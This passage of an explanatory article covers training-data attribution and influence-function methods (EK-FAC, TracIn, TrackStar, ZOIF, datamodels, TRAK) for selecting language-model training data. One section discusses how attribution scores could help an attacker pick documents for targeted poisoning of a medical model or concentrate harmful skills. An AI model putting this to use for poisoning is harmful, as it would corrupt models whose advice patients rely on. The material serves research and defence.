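# Using training-data attribution and influence functions to choose training data

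## What is training-data attribution, and why would anyone choose data with it?

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. The behaviour, known as the target, can be anything measurable, such as the model's error on a set of exam questions, how often it gives harmful answers, or the probability it assigns to a single sentence. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern field to 2017, when Koh and Liang applied the influence function, a tool from 1970s robust statistics, to deep learning. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how the target would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

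Much of the early interest in training-data attribution was in explaining models' predictions and fixing their errors, for instance by finding the mislabelled photograph behind a wrong classification. But an estimate of how an example affected one model can also suggest what data to train the next one on. Developers of language models have good reason to want this guidance, because they leave out most of the text they could train on.

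### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the probability it gives each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). During training, the program runs over a passage and compares its prediction at each point with the token that actually comes next. The loss is the score of that comparison, and the higher the probability the model gave the actual token, the lower the loss.

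The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of passages, many times over.

This procedure makes attribution hard because every example changes the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which example caused which change. The size of the change also depends on when the example appears in training. A passage that the model already predicts well produces a small gradient and hardly changes the parameters, though the same passage might have changed them considerably a month earlier.

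Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous general collection of text and gives the model its grammar, most of its facts and many of its skills. Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, often questions paired with good answers, to give the model a speciality or a particular manner. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute publishes all of the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages of at most 100 billion tokens each followed, and then the team tuned the model on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks that earn a reward. A fine-tuning set can be small enough for one person to read, like the sets of 5,900 examples in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*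 (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026).

### Why developers have to choose

The web holds far more text than anyone trains on, and much of it is spam, boilerplate or copies. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. It used simple rules to remove spam sites, pages that were too short or too long, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. The team then added scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedias, for a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, and built a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from it. It repeated the web pages it rated best up to seven times and dropped the worst, so the mix used fewer than two in five of the pool's documents.

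Nobody can make such choices by reading the documents. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) opens with the observation that datasets have grown faster than people's ability to curate them. The Olmo team got its ratings from a classifier, a small program trained to recognise text that resembles a sample of explanations and helpful conversations. The team tested different proportions of topics on small trial models, but it judged single documents by what the text looks like.

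A text's appearance may be a poor guide to its effect on a model trained on it. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for attribution, argues that neither an example's wording nor its meaning is usually enough to predict its influence. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds that a document's value depends on what the model has already learned. For example, any quality classifier would accept a clear textbook page about aspirin, but the page adds almost nothing to a model that has already trained on forty pages like it. The classifier might well reject an ugly table of drug interactions, even though the table could contain exactly the information the model lacks. Attribution is meant to rank both documents by their estimated effect on a target the developer cares about.

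### Absent, reweighted or replaced

"Effect" here means the difference between the existing model and the one that would exist if the training data had been different. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) ask how the model's behaviour would change if one or more data points were added to or removed from the training set.

The direct way to measure how a document affects a model is to change the data and train again. This is impractical for a large model, so researchers use estimates instead. Ettinger and colleagues put the training run for their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or roughly $2.75 million at market prices, and a full answer would need one such run for each of several billion documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the question "what if the data had been different"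 has a definite answer only once we specify the behaviour to explain, the change to the data, and the process by which the model responds to that change, whether full retraining or a single further training step. Two methods that differ on any of these can rank the same documents differently without either being wrong.

The change to the data matters most to people who plan to act on the ranking. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general model on several thousand health questions and answers from an online forum. The model then wrongly tells a pregnant user that a drug is safe. One answer in the fine-tuning set makes the same false claim.

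Suppose first that the training set had not included this answer. If no other text in the set mentions the drug, and the model has learned the answer thoroughly, then retraining without it may make the claim disappear. In that case, the answer matters a great deal when we measure influence by removal.

If the answer instead stays in the training data and counts slightly more in the loss, the model changes very little, because it already repeats the claim with confidence. Measured by reweighting, the answer therefore looks unimportant. An investigator who assumes that removing it would also have little effect will wrongly rule out the document responsible for the claim. Deng and colleagues report a similar objection to influence functions, that they tend to rank an example as uninfluential when the model predicts it confidently.

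Replacing a document also requires deciding what to put in its place. If a developer replaces the forum answer with a pharmacist's correction, the model may learn the opposite claim, whereas if the replacement is a recipe, the model relies on what it learned about the drug in pretraining. Choosing data nearly always involves replacement, because a developer with a fixed token budget who drops one document trains on another in its place. Matlin and colleagues consider replacing the whole mixture, comparing models trained on different blends of data. They list replacement, removal and reweighting as distinct counterfactuals, and warn that an estimate made for one of these actions does not justify taking another.

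The effect of removing data also depends on how much is removed at once. If forty forum posts repeat the false claim, removing any one of them has about zero effect, because the model still learns the claim from the other thirty-nine. The forty individual effects therefore add up to about zero, even though removing all forty posts might end the behaviour. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image-generating models, therefore defines influence for a whole group, by comparing the full model with one trained without any of the group's data.

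### Data that shaped an answer, and text that agrees with it

Searching the training data for text that resembles the model's answer can be useful, but it doesn't show whether that text influenced the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution" used by separate research communities. A corroborative source supports what the model said, while a contributive source is a piece of training data that matters to the model's having said it, judged against a model trained without that piece.

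Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer from any model, whether or not the model trained on the page. Whether a training document contributed to the answer depends on what this particular model would have said without it. Under one test they propose, the document counts as contributive if the model would otherwise have answered only "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length in other units.

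The tool OLMoTrace shows how easily the two kinds of attribution can be confused. It takes a model's answer and, within seconds, finds passages in trillions of tokens of training data that match parts of it word for word. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), who present the tool in *OLMoTrace*, caution users against reading the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true, so a match by itself establishes neither kind of attribution.

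For the health assistant, this kind of search would quickly find the forum answer about the drug. That answer may be the cause, but the model might have said the same thing without it, having learned to reassure people from several hundred other answers in the set. Those answers don't have to mention the drug or pregnancy. Cheng and colleagues point out that removing the training examples most similar to an output doesn't necessarily change the output much.

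Attribution itself can also favour text that only resembles the target. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept Influence* that when the target is one particular response, the top-ranked text often merely shares its words. Finding the source of a model's habit of giving bad advice therefore requires defining the target as the habit. They do this by using as the target a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents the trait.

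### Four uses for one ranking

If the developer of the health assistant has a credible score for every training document, the most obvious use of the scores is to improve the assistant. The target is the model's loss on a set of questions that physicians have answered well, and the developer favours documents that lowered this loss, according to the scores. But the scores describe a model that has already been trained. Matlin and colleagues stress that data that helped build an ability may be redundant afterwards, while data that did little at first may become useful once the model has learned enough to benefit from it.

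The developer can also set the target as the rate of harmful answers, delete the documents that raise it most, and train again. Kowal and colleagues test this on, among other things, a fine-tuning set in which half the examples are sound and half are bad medical advice. Paulo and colleagues look for the most damaging examples in sets made up entirely of bad advice on cars, careers or education. Safety researchers care about such narrow datasets because a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one field can turn harmful on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. A developer who checked only the medical answers could therefore miss most of the problem.

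An audit starts with a harmful output and tries to trace it back to the training data. If a patient is harmed by following the assistant's advice, a hospital or regulator may want to know whether the error came from the forum, a licensed textbook or pretraining. The auditor has to be right about particular documents, because other people will rely on the findings to assign blame or money, whereas a developer deleting data can tolerate many wrong scores if the retrained model is safer overall. Cheng and colleagues include tools for outside audits of training data among the systems that attribution might make possible, and think these tools could work without making the data public.

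An attacker who wants the assistant to give bad advice might also use attribution. Poisoning a training set does not require it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a simulated attack in which researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. But if an attacker can slip in only a few documents, attribution might help them choose the ones that would do the most harm. A developer would use the same information to decide which documents to delete.

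This reversibility is the main reason the subject matters for safety. If a score marks an example as a source of harmful behaviour, someone can use it to delete the example or to add more like it. Both Kowal and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues delete data from one end of the ranking to weaken the bad behaviour and from the other end to concentrate it. Matlin and colleagues warn that the maps of sources that help with audits could also guide targeted poisoning or concentrate harmful skills. Attribution could also raise risk without an attacker. Cheng and colleagues expect its most promising contribution to safety to be a better understanding of why models behave as they do, but they also say it may speed up capabilities research enough to increase large-scale risks.

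Access to attribution tools will probably be uneven, whether or not researchers publish them. Scoring training documents requires access to them, and the leading laboratories keep theirs private for commercial and legal reasons. Cheng and colleagues therefore expect most of these laboratories to use attribution in-house to improve their own models.

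## How do influence functions score a training example?

An influence function gives the rate at which the target changes as one document's weight in the loss rises. To predict the effect of adding or deleting the document, one assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole change in weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives the formula for this rate, and many later methods are versions of it that need less compute.

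### The derivation

The loss on example z is L(z, θ), where θ denotes the model's parameters. Training aims to find the parameters θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N examples. If we give one example z extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves a little, and we want to know how far.

At a minimum the gradient is zero. The gradient now has two parts, which must cancel at the new minimum:

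∇J(θ_new) + ε ∇L(z, θ_new) = 0

Call the shift from θ* to the new minimum Δ. The gradient of J was zero at θ*, so after a small move it is approximately HΔ. Here H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope in each direction changes as the parameters move. The second part is already small because ε is small, so we can evaluate it at the old minimum. That leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore

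Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Dividing by ε gives the rate at which the parameters move. A developer cares about the target f rather than the parameters, and the chain rule converts one rate into the other:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The influence of z is a single number, the rate at which f changes as the weight of z rises. Deleting z removes a weight of 1/N, so the estimated effect on f is the influence multiplied by −1/N. A helpful example has a negative influence if f is a loss and a positive influence if f is the probability of an answer.

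### What each factor measures

In the health assistant example, the last factor, ∇L(z, θ*), measures how strongly the forum answer about the drug would change the parameters, and in which direction. If the model has learned that answer thoroughly, this factor is close to zero, and so is the score. Koh and Liang point out that examples with a high loss have a large effect on the parameters, so a few outliers can dominate a model.

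The first factor, ∇f, shows which parameters the target depends on. Training on a document about football may change the model a lot, but the document scores near zero if the parameters it changes don't affect drug advice.

The Hessian in the middle accounts for the rest of the training set. Where the average loss curves steeply, even a small move makes the model worse on many other examples, so one document can't move the parameters far. Where the loss is nearly flat, one document can move them a long way. Suppose a model has two parameters and the target depends equally on both. Document A has a gradient of size 2 on the first parameter only, and document B has a gradient of size 1 on the second only. Without the Hessian, A looks twice as important as B. But if the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, dividing each gradient by the curvature gives 0.02 for A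 and 1 for B, which makes B fifty times as important.

Koh and Liang compared influence scores with and without the Hessian for a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. Including it showed that many of those 7s were harmful, because the model treated them as quite different from the test image.

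### A worked example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the model is a single guess θ, and the loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 3. The second derivative of the average loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

The gradient of the loss on 6 is θ − 6, or −3 at θ*. Adding weight to 6 therefore raises θ at a rate of 3 per unit of weight. Deleting 6 removes a weight of one third, so the formula predicts that θ falls by 1, from 3 to 2. The actual value after deletion is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

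Now let the target be the loss on a new point at 0, which is ½θ². At θ*, this loss is 4.5 and its gradient is 3. The influence of 6 on this target is −3 × 1 × (−3) = 9, so the formula predicts that deleting 6 lowers the target loss by 3. The actual loss falls from 4.5 to 1.125, a drop of 3.375.

| Number deleted | New θ, predicted | New θ, actual | Change in target loss, predicted | Change in target loss, actual |
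|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 | +2 | +3.5 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 | +1 | +1.625 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | −3 | −3.375 |

Every predicted shift in θ is a third too small because H includes the curvature from all three numbers. Deleting a number also removes its share of the curvature, so θ moves further than predicted. In this model the actual shift is N/(N − 1) times the predicted one, a factor of 1.5 for three numbers and almost exactly 1 for a million.

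The formula also treats the target loss as a straight line when it is a curve. For the number 6, this second error partly offsets the first, so the prediction is more accurate than it would be with the first error alone. For the numbers 1 and 2, the two errors add up. The formula still ranks the three numbers correctly, which is nearly all a developer needs if they only want to rank documents.

### Why nobody inverts the Hessian of a language model

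The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that makes 49 billion billion entries, which would take up about 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Koh and Liang never write out the matrix, because the formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector. An iterative procedure can approximate that product from a series of faster ones, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. They compute H⁻¹∇f first, once per target, so that they can compare the same vector with the gradients of any number of training documents.

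This was still too slow for language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard iterative method, LiSSA, often needs thousands of steps for an accurate answer and has to start again for each new target. Researchers had previously applied influence functions only to models with up to 300 million parameters, and Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion.

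### EK-FAC: a Hessian in small pieces

EK-FAC is an approximation to the Hessian that comes from earlier work on faster training. It first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, which is computed as if the model's outputs changed linearly with the parameters. It then ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer.

A block is still far too big to invert. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its block has about 4.5 million billion entries. But the gradient of a layer's weights is a product of two shorter vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If the two vary independently, the block splits into one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients. Together these have 285 million entries, and a computer can invert each separately.

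Because the independence is only approximate, EK-FAC uses the two small matrices only to choose directions, then remeasures the curvature along each one. This step is the "eigenvalue correction", the E in EK-FAC. It may not be worthwhile. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *Under the Influence* because it requires another pass over the data and, in their experience, does not clearly improve attribution.

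Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention parameters, which carry information from one token to another. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of leaving them out on a language model with about 1.6 million such parameters in all. The accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523, and the scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds. The paper describes this as a good tradeoff for large models.

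Once EK-FAC had reduced the computation needed for the curvature, computing the training gradients became the main bottleneck. Computing one for every sequence in the pretraining data takes as much computation as pretraining itself, and a simple search would repeat that work for every target. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it. The first was a keyword filter, which kept the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the target. This took little computation, but it missed cases in which the model had learned from text that expressed a similar idea in different words. The second was to compress the target vectors so that hundreds fitted in memory at once, then compare all of them with each training gradient as it was computed. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, which was at least 10 million sequences in most experiments.

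Grosse and colleagues found small influence scores. When the target is the log-probability of an answer, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many examples together, which suggests that a developer who wants to change a typical behaviour will have to add or remove many documents.

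### TracIn: no Hessian at all

Dropping the Hessian takes the least computation. The score is then the dot product of the target's gradient and the document's gradient, usually called gradient similarity. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derive a score of this kind without referring to a minimum. Their method, TracIn, is based on the actual training run. The ideal score for a document z is the total reduction in the target's loss from the training steps that used z. Summed over all documents, the ideal scores equal the total reduction in the target's loss over the whole run.

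For a small step, the change in loss is about the learning rate η times the dot product of the two gradients. Replaying every step would be impractical, so TracIn adds up the products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

Here z′ is the target example, θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i, and a positive score means the document is helpful. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the checkpoint version has the side benefit of scoring identical documents equally. The step-by-step version almost certainly gives them different scores, because the training run used them at different times.

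Pruthi and colleagues argue that when the data contain near copies, measuring the effect of the training steps on an example, as TracIn does, is better than estimating the effect of removing it. TracIn would give each of the forty forum posts with the same false claim credit for its own training steps. That helps a developer find the whole group, but it is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a single post.

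Each checkpoint requires a new set of gradients, so many users compute scores from only the last checkpoint, which *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls GradDot. Pruthi and colleagues had warned against this because gradients are tiny by the end of training and the scores can be noisy. In their test on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the final one did. Another common change is to divide each gradient by its length, which keeps outliers with huge gradients from always ranking at the top. However, a document the model has already learned can then rank as high as one that would still teach it a lot.

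Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the plain dot product, which leaves out the Hessian, on a model with 810 million parameters. The sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while the dot product's top sequences had no noticeable connection to it.

### TrackStar and LoGra: compressed gradients

A gradient from a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of several hundred million documents is impractical. Random projection makes storage possible by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. The dot products of the short vectors approximate those of the original gradients. At 10,000 numbers per document, 365 million documents would need about 7 terabytes. Projection adds some random error to every score, and halving the error takes about four times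 the storage.

TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), builds an index of such vectors. The paper applies it to models of up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 365 million passages of web text. TrackStar compares each query with every candidate passage, without first filtering the passages by keyword. The computation required grows in proportion to model size and dataset size.

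TrackStar still uses a form of curvature. It makes one pass over the data to measure how the compressed gradients vary together, then uses the resulting matrix, which is small enough to invert, in place of the Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues call this matrix a "pseudo-Hessian". TrackStar computes it from gradients on real text, whereas EK-FAC uses gradients on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, which Grosse and colleagues consider the sounder basis for estimating curvature.

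LoGra, the method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), compresses earlier. It shrinks a layer's inputs and its output gradients separately before multiplying them, so it never has to compute the full-sized gradient. The paper aims to work out how much to pay the people who supply training data. It reports that LoGra is about as accurate as methods that need more computation and scales to models with billions of parameters.

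### ZOIF: forward passes only

All of these methods compute gradients, which takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store every layer's intermediate results until it has worked backwards through the network. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this storage by only running the model forwards.

One method first estimates the gradient of the target loss by nudging all the parameters in a random direction, recording how much the target loss changes, and averaging over 30 such directions. It then searches by trial and error for a shift in the parameters that changes the gradient of the average training loss by exactly the target gradient. For small shifts, the result is H⁻¹∇f. Finally, it moves the parameters slightly along that shift and measures how much the loss on each candidate document changes.

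ZOIF's first two stages need about ten times as much computation as they would with ordinary gradients. The last stage needs a third less, because it runs two forward passes per document instead of a forward and a backward pass. With a large pool of documents, this stage takes most of the time. Scoring 200,000 examples with Llama-2-7B took 40 hours instead of 43. Peak memory fell from 34 to 13 gigabytes during the search for the shift, but only from 15.5 to 13 during scoring. ZOIF is therefore most useful on hardware with too little memory for the gradient version.

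ZOIF loses precision because 30 random directions only roughly approximate a gradient with millions of entries. He and colleagues reduce this problem for every model above 70 million parameters by computing scores from only a small set of added parameters, known as a LoRA adapter.

Their results also suggest that including the Hessian does not always improve data selection. They used several versions of the scores to choose fine-tuning data for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. With ordinary gradients, the average test score was 47.9 without the Hessian and between 50.2 and 51.0 with it. The Hessian made no clear difference with ZOIF's estimated gradients, where the average was 51.7 without it and between 50.9 and 52.0 with it.

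| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main cost | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Approximates H⁻¹∇f step by step | Often thousands of steps per target | Little, but it is too slow for large models |
| EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One fit per model, then a gradient per document | Interactions between layers |
| TracIn | None | A gradient per document at every checkpoint | The resistance of the other training data |
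| TrackStar | Covariance of compressed gradients | A gradient per document, then storage | Detail lost in projection, and gradient size |
| LoGra | Works with compressed gradients | A compressed gradient per document, then storage | Detail lost in projection |
| ZOIF | Searches for H⁻¹∇f with forward passes | Slow preparation, then two forward passes per document | Precision of the target gradient |

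### What the formula estimates in a real network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually break both assumptions. Developers stop training early to save money or to prevent overfitting, so the average gradient is not zero. Large networks also have directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. In other directions the curvature may be negative, which reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

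The original formula performs poorly in practice, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports. The usual repair is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and to add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction:

−∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In the example with three numbers, λ = 1 would double the curvature and halve the predicted shift, from 1 to 0.5. Damping affects the flattest directions most. If λ is very large, it far outweighs the real curvature, and the scores rank documents just as gradient similarity does. The choice of λ therefore affects the ranking, but the derivation doesn't determine its value. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

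Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the damped formula estimates. They trained five kinds of network on handwritten digits, deleted 20 random examples one at a time, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual one. When they retrained from scratch, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the five networks. When they continued training the existing model without the example, it ranged from −0.28 to 0.51. Twenty deletions are too few to estimate any one of these correlations precisely, but overall the formula did not predict the effect of retraining.

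Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to three causes. A network retrained from scratch can settle at a different minimum, while the formula only describes the area around the existing one. Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values. A model that has not finished training also changes when it trains for longer, regardless of which example is removed. Treating a curve as a straight line and approximating the inverse caused much smaller errors.

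The damped formula is a good estimate of a different quantity, called the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it for a deletion, one raises the existing model's loss on the deleted example while penalising changes in its predictions on the training data and movement of its parameters. The formula's correlation with the resulting change in test loss was between 0.81 and 0.99. The rank correlation, which matters more for choosing data, was weaker in some networks and ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the damped formula is the exact influence on this response function. That is true for a tiny change in an example's weight, but deleting the whole example is a larger change.

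The forum answer's score therefore estimates how the existing health assistant would change if the developer made it partly unlearn that answer and otherwise behave as before. It does not estimate what a new assistant, trained from scratch without the answer, would tell the pregnant user. The score is probably good enough for a developer choosing data for further training of the same model, but an auditor who has to decide whether the forum answer caused the harm needs an estimate of what the new assistant would say.

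Koh and Liang's own test had looked more encouraging, with a reported correlation of 0.86 on a network that had not finished training. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing state, so the test left out one of the three main causes of mismatch.

Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require predicting the results of retraining exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues add that retraining is an unstable standard, since its results vary with chance. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious about their own EK-FAC scores, which they checked only against the proximal Bregman response function. They expect influence functions to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex new circuits.

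The estimates also get worse as the change to the data grows. When Bae and colleagues deleted more examples at once, the error from treating a curve as a straight line rose sharply. This matters when developers use the scores to build a new training set, because they may be replacing millions of documents.

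## How can one predict what a whole changed dataset would do?

Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing many documents by adding up their individual scores. Influence scores can be added because the formula treats the target as a linear function of every document's weight, as Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) note in *TRAK*. The sum is accurate only if each document's effect doesn't depend on which others are in the training set.

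### Copies and combinations

When forty forum posts made the same false claim, the sum of their individual effects was far smaller than their combined effect. This can happen with just two copies of the forum answer. Suppose we measure the margin by which the health assistant prefers the false claim to the true one, so it repeats the false claim whenever the margin is positive. Say the margin is 5.0 with both copies, 4.8 with one and −3.0 with neither. Deleting either copy alone lowers the margin by 0.2, so adding the two scores gives a predicted drop of 0.4 for deleting both. The actual drop is 8.0, and the assistant switches to the true claim.

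A sum of scores can also be too large. One document might list a drug as an ingredient of a branded cream, and another might describe how the drug can harm a fetus. If the assistant needs both documents to warn a pregnant user about the cream, deleting either one removes the whole warning, so the two scores add up to twice the effect of deleting both.

### The order of training

A document's effect also depends on when the model trains on it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. During the first stage, the training example for "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. Once the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made it worse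 at "sparrow".

Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern by retraining without individual examples. They also left each example out for only part of the run, and the loss changed most when they left it out at the point where its estimated influence peaked.

Similar changes appeared in Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints. Such models learn induction early, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the same passage. The influence of induction tokens on one another began to grow about 128 steps into training, peaked at around 30,000 steps and then fell. In a separate small model, giving these patterns extra weight just as the skill began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

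A single score for the whole training run can hide effects that differ between stages. Lee and colleagues warn that if a document helps at one stage and harms at another, methods that add up its effects over training may give a total near zero. That total may be correct for that run, but it is a poor guide for a developer who plans to use the document at only one stage of the next run.

### Datamodels: learning from many changed datasets

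The most direct solution is to train on many different subsets of the data and look for a pattern in the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, draw random subsets of a fixed size, train a model from scratch on each, and record the target. They then fit a regression that predicts the target from which examples were in the subset:

predicted target = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

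Here xᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 otherwise, and the weight βᵢ is the example's score. The regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, on the assumption that most examples hardly affect any one prediction. It uses no information about what the examples contain.

A datamodel is still a sum of scores, but its scores come from large changes to the data. If every subset is a random half of the training set, about a quarter of the subsets contain both copies of the forum answer, half contain one, and a quarter contain neither. Without the penalty, the best-fitting line gives each copy a weight of 4.

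| Copies in the training set | Actual margin | Predicted from single deletions | Predicted by the datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| One | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Neither | −3.0 | 4.6 | −1.1 |

The datamodel correctly predicts that the assistant will stop repeating the claim when both copies are gone. But it also predicts that deleting one copy will lower the margin by 4, when the true drop is 0.2. No straight line can fit all three cases (two copies, one copy and none), so the fitted weights depend on which cases are common in the subsets. If each subset kept 99% of the data, nearly all would contain at least one copy, and each copy's weight would fall to about 0.3. A developer should therefore fit the datamodel on subsets that differ from the full data about as much as the planned training set will.

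Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. On new random subsets of the training images, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 training images identified using the datamodels (0.4% of the data) made the classifier get the photograph wrong.

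This required training 300,000 models on the half-size subsets alone. Each took only 17 seconds, so a machine with eight processors could train them all in about a week, and the same models were used for every test photograph. But 300,000 training runs of the largest Olmo 3 model would cost over $800 billion. Anyone using datamodels for language models therefore has to use far fewer runs, or small models whose results may not carry over to large ones. DsDm, a method for choosing pretraining data, estimates the datamodel's weights with less compute.

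### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels also suggest a way to test any other attribution method, which Park and colleagues call the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To compute it for one target, a researcher:

1. draws random subsets of the training data, often 100 or more;
2. predicts the target for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it;
3. trains a model on each subset and measures the actual target; and
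4. calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values.

A method's LDS is its average score over many targets. A value of 1 means the method always puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its predictions are unrelated to the actual results. Because training involves chance, Park and colleagues trained five models on each subset and averaged their results.

The LDS is the best general test, since it compares predictions with real retraining, but it has two weaknesses for anyone choosing data. It measures only the order of the predictions, so a method can score 1 and still be wrong about the size of every effect. It also uses random subsets, while a developer removes the documents with the worst scores, which may well be near copies of one another. If a test removes a random 1% of the data, only about one subset in 10,000 removes both copies of the forum answer.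 A method that fails completely on duplicates could still have an excellent LDS.

### TRAK: the same predictions from fewer models

TRAK aims to match datamodels with a handful of trained models. It treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters, which is roughly true close to their trained values. This turns a complicated network into a logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. The inputs to this regression are the gradients of the model's output on each example. TRAK shortens them by random projection, as TrackStar does. The scores for a target z are then

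φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where φ(z) is the shortened gradient for the target and Φ is a table of the shortened gradients for all training examples. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. Q contains, for each training example, one minus the probability that the model gives its correct answer, so an example that the model has learned thoroughly gets a low score.

Up to this point, TRAK is close to an influence function and would miss the two forum answers for the same reason. But Park and colleagues compute the formula on several models, each trained on a different random subset, and average the results, partly to handle duplicates. Some of the models will have been trained on neither copy, so they give the false claim a low probability, and both copies keep a substantial value in Q. Finally, TRAK sets very small scores to zero to reduce noise.

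On CIFAR-10 and on a language task in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK predicted the results of retraining as well as datamodels did, with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. Influence functions and TracIn took about as long as TRAK, but their predictions were much worse.

### SOURCE: following training in segments

Datamodels and TRAK don't use the order in which a model saw its data. Another family of methods, known as unrolling, works through the training run step by step. If a document's gradient at step k is gₖ, then the document moves the parameters by −ηₖgₖ, where η is the learning rate. (The batch size only rescales this.) Every later step changes that shift, and by the end of a run of T steps it has become approximately

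−(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) ηₖgₖ

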